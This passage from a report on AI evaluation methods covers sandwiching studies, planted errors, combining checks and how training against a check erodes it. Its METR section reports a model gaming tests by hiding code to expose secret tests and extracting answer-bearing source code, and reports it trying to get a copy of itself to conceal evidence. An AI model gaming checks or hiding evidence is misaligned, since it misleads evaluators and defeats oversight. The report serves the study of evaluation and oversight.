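These results come from four people per task, after Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who had done better alone than the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible for questions beyond human knowledge. Their confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. On MMLU, when the group's combined confidence in an answer reached the maximum of 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time.

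In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model on an MMLU question were less likely to get it right. They suspect that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. This would raise accuracy without participants detecting any of the model's errors, and would help less as models came to know everything the participants knew.

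Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on topics that few participants knew. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The model's initial answer was right on three of the four. The participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its initial answer.

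Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong, so they caught 37.5% of the errors. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. About 80% of the answers they accepted were correct, up from 75% before checking. The 72 corrections overstate what their questioning achieved, because in 20 of them the model itself supported the correct answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues credited successful questioning in only 40 of the 72.

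In the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave participants more time and let them search the web. They paid 106 freelancers to read GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then research the question for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers received a list of points to investigate, also written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Ten others who never saw GPT-4's answers were right 73% of the time. After their research, the freelancers who saw GPT-4's answers were more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

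At the basic pay rate of $17.50 per question, testing one human judge on 60 wrong answers costs $1,050, and testing them on 299 costs more than $5,200. Including correct answers in the test costs extra.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked factual claims, either unaided or with one of nine kinds of AI assistance. When the model was highly confident, its ratings were more accurate than the raters', assisted or not, but people were more accurate when its confidence was low. This is a good reason to send people the uncertain cases, but then nobody would look for the model's confident mistakes.

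*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) extends sandwiching beyond multiple-choice questions. Someone without much software expertise guides a model as it writes a document. An expert who took no part then judges how well the document matches what that person wanted, so the measurement is only as reliable as the expert's judgment.

### Planting a complete truth

Some questions have no experts who can grade the answers. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a small model intended to learn how people from many cultures decide who should receive scarce aid first. If the model inferred from real choices that one ethical criterion outweighs another, nobody could look up whether it was right.

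Nowak therefore invented a population whose preferences, hidden groups and biases were fixed in advance, and simulated 104 million responses from it. The model trained on these responses without access to the preset values, and Nowak then compared what it had learned with those values. The model passed all 16 tests specified beforehand. It ranked the seven criteria in the correct order but recovered the hidden groups less completely, scoring 0.671 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random grouping averages 0.

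The model has not yet been trained on real data, and Nowak acknowledges that two of the 16 tests are weaker than their titles suggest. The planted values will stay secret until August 2030 to avoid influencing future participants, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. The real study will be far smaller, with several thousand comparisons for each group of participants. Nowak cites a guideline of at least 50 observations per weight in a neural network. One component of the model has 2,353 weights, so by that guideline it would need about 118,000 observations.

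Recovering a planted truth is also easier when the simulation follows the model's own assumptions. The simulated people seem to make their choices by the same kind of formula that the model fits, and real people may not. A second simulation, built by someone else on different assumptions, would be a harder test. For instance, estimating accuracy from agreement works perfectly on simulated models that err independently but can fail on ones that share errors.

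### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Mutation testing assumes that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so real faults are small. It also assumes that complex faults arise from simple ones, so tests that catch the simple ones will catch most of the complex ones too. Neither assumption is safe for a system that has learned a false idea and applies it everywhere.

In the earlier example with events A and B, lowering only the probability of A from 0.8 to 0.5 puts it below the 0.6 given for "A and B", so a consistency check catches the error. If the evaluator instead plants the whole set of consistent false answers, the check finds nothing wrong. A check that catches 60 out of 60 single changes may still miss every consistent set of false answers, so the evaluator should plant both kinds of error and report the results separately.

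One way to test whether planted errors resemble natural ones is to collect natural errors that were found by other means, such as the sign error in OpenAI's withdrawn manuscript, and run the check on the original answers. If the check catches 95% of planted errors but only 60% of these, the planted ones were too easy to catch. Similar rates would be reassuring, but the comparison includes only natural errors that somebody found, and those nobody has found may be harder to catch.

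Evaluators could also ask judges to tell planted errors from natural ones. If the judges can, the planted errors differ in some way that might also make them easier to catch. Where a more reliable check exists but takes more resources, evaluators can get the most direct evidence by applying it to a random sample of answers that the less demanding check accepted. If it finds 15 errors in a sample of 300, they can estimate, without using planted errors, that about 5% of accepted answers are wrong.

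### Whether detection holds as systems improve

Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. When the solver was stronger, judges caught a much smaller share of the errors and accepted a slightly larger share of the correct answers. When the problems were harder, judges rejected more correct answers, but the share of errors they caught did not clearly change.

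A detection rate measured on today's system is therefore likely to be too high for its successor. Suppose one system is right 60% of the time and a judge catches 80% of its errors. Then 8% of all its answers are wrong but accepted. If a better system is right 90% of the time but the judge catches only 40% of its errors, 6% of its answers are wrong but accepted. The better system makes 75% fewer errors, but the number that get past the judge falls by only 25%.

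Zhou and colleagues saw something similar when GPT-4o filtered the answers of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The filter reduced the larger model's lead over the smaller one by about 76%. A better judge doesn't always help. With strong solvers, GPT-4o sometimes improved the results no more than a much smaller judge did, because neither improved them much.

Evaluators can look for this decline by testing the same judge on a series of increasingly capable systems. If it catches 80%, 70% and 60% of the errors of three successive systems, 50% is a better guess for the next one than their average, 70%. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study that did this with four games and found that oversight succeeded less often in all of them as the overseen system grew stronger. More encouragingly, Recchia and colleagues report that judges of debates in that study did no worse when the debaters were more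 capable, though the questions did not get harder.

The trend could also stop holding once no person can follow the answer. Evaluators can imitate that situation by using weaker judges on questions with known answers, but the gap between a novice and an expert may differ from the gap between an expert and a superhuman system.

### Combining two checks

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of errors, and an answer has to pass both. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of errors get through.

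Now suppose that a tenth of all errors are invisible to both checks, although each still misses 20% overall. Each check then misses one ninth of the other errors, and the share that gets through is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² ≈ 11%

Further checks with the same blind spot add almost nothing.

| Number of checks | Errors that get through if misses are independent | If a tenth are invisible to all checks |
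|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

False alarms keep accumulating, however. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, independently of the others, five checks reject 23% of them.

To measure the overlap, an evaluator can run both checks on the same planted errors. If each check misses 40 out of 200, and the misses are independent, about 8 errors should get past both. If 22 do, the checks probably share a blind spot. This test can only reveal blind spots that the planted errors fall into.

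*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) also accounts for failed repairs of errors that checkers catch. In the example with two checks, if one in ten attempted repairs fails, the share of errors that remain rises from 11% to 20%. Discarding rejected answers instead of repairing them avoids this problem.

Running every check on every answer may cost too much. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses policies in which a cheap check scores each answer, and the score determines whether to accept it, reject it or send it to an expensive check. The scores have to distinguish between answers. If 70% of answers are correct and the cheap check gives every answer a 70% chance of being correct, its probabilities are accurate on average but useless for deciding which answers to send on. A wrong answer that scores high enough is also accepted without ever reaching the expensive check.

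### When a system learns to pass

Using a check to train a system, or to choose between systems, changes the errors that the check has to catch. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, and the check accepts every correct answer. Nine tenths of the wrong answers are of a kind that the check catches 95% of the time, and it never catches the rest. The developer then trains the system to reproduce the mixture of answers that passed.

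| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 70% | 94% |
| Wrong answers that the check catches | 86% | 29% |
| Answers that pass | 74% | 98% |
| Passing answers that are correct | 94% | 96% |

Training has made the system much more accurate, but the check now misses most of the system's remaining errors. Passing the check raised confidence in an answer from 70% to 94% before training, but now raises it only from 94% to 96%.

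The outcome can be worse if training leads the system to new ways of passing, as when the solver in Google DeepMind's experiment began to impersonate its judge. The pass rate rises whether the system is becoming more accurate or better at fooling the check, so it can't be used to tell the two apart. Developers can keep one check out of both training and selection, and can plant new errors after training to measure the detection rate again. Choosing the best of twenty training runs by their scores on a check counts as selection, even if no run trained on that check.

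Some checks resist this pressure better than others. Training can't produce a wrong matrix product that usually passes Freivalds' test, though a system could still attack the surrounding software, for example by reading the random numbers in advance.

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had trouble measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for this reason. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. On some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden strategies. For instance, it hid code in its submissions to expose a secret set of tests, and it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

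| How METR scored detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts at the same tasks. Even the lowest could be too high, because METR could mark down only the cheating it detected. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

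METR took some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It warned that if later models misbehave much less, they may have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning. Such training would have rewarded the model for hiding its intentions there. METR's agreement with OpenAI required OpenAI to approve the post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

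A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. METR says that telling these apart would require evaluators to have deep access to a developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release tests don't provide.

### The five kinds of check compared

| Check | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
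| Looking for contradictions | Related questions, and a relation that their correct answers must satisfy | Misreadings, random variation and answers that change with the wording | Wrong answers that satisfy every relation tested | Low: a few extra queries per question, once someone has found the relations |
| Comparing several models | Models that make different mistakes | Errors that only some of the models make | Errors that all the models share | Low to moderate: at least one run of each extra model |
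| Questioning or debate before a judge | An opponent who can find the flaw, and a judge who can settle the disputed point | Errors that someone can locate and explain | Falsehoods that both sides believe, flaws that neither can locate, and errors hidden by persuasive rhetoric | Moderate with a model as judge, high with people |
| Verifying claims separately | A certificate, a formal proof or an answer that divides into parts | Wrong calculations, invalid steps and invented sources | Omissions, formal statements that don't match the question, and weak inferences from true claims | From seconds of computing to weeks of expert work |
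| Waiting for outcomes | A precise question, a dated prediction and an observable result | Errors that affect the result, including consistent and shared ones | Errors whose consequences nobody observes, and small differences in accuracy without hundreds of cases | Little work for most forecasts but a long delay; experiments can be expensive |
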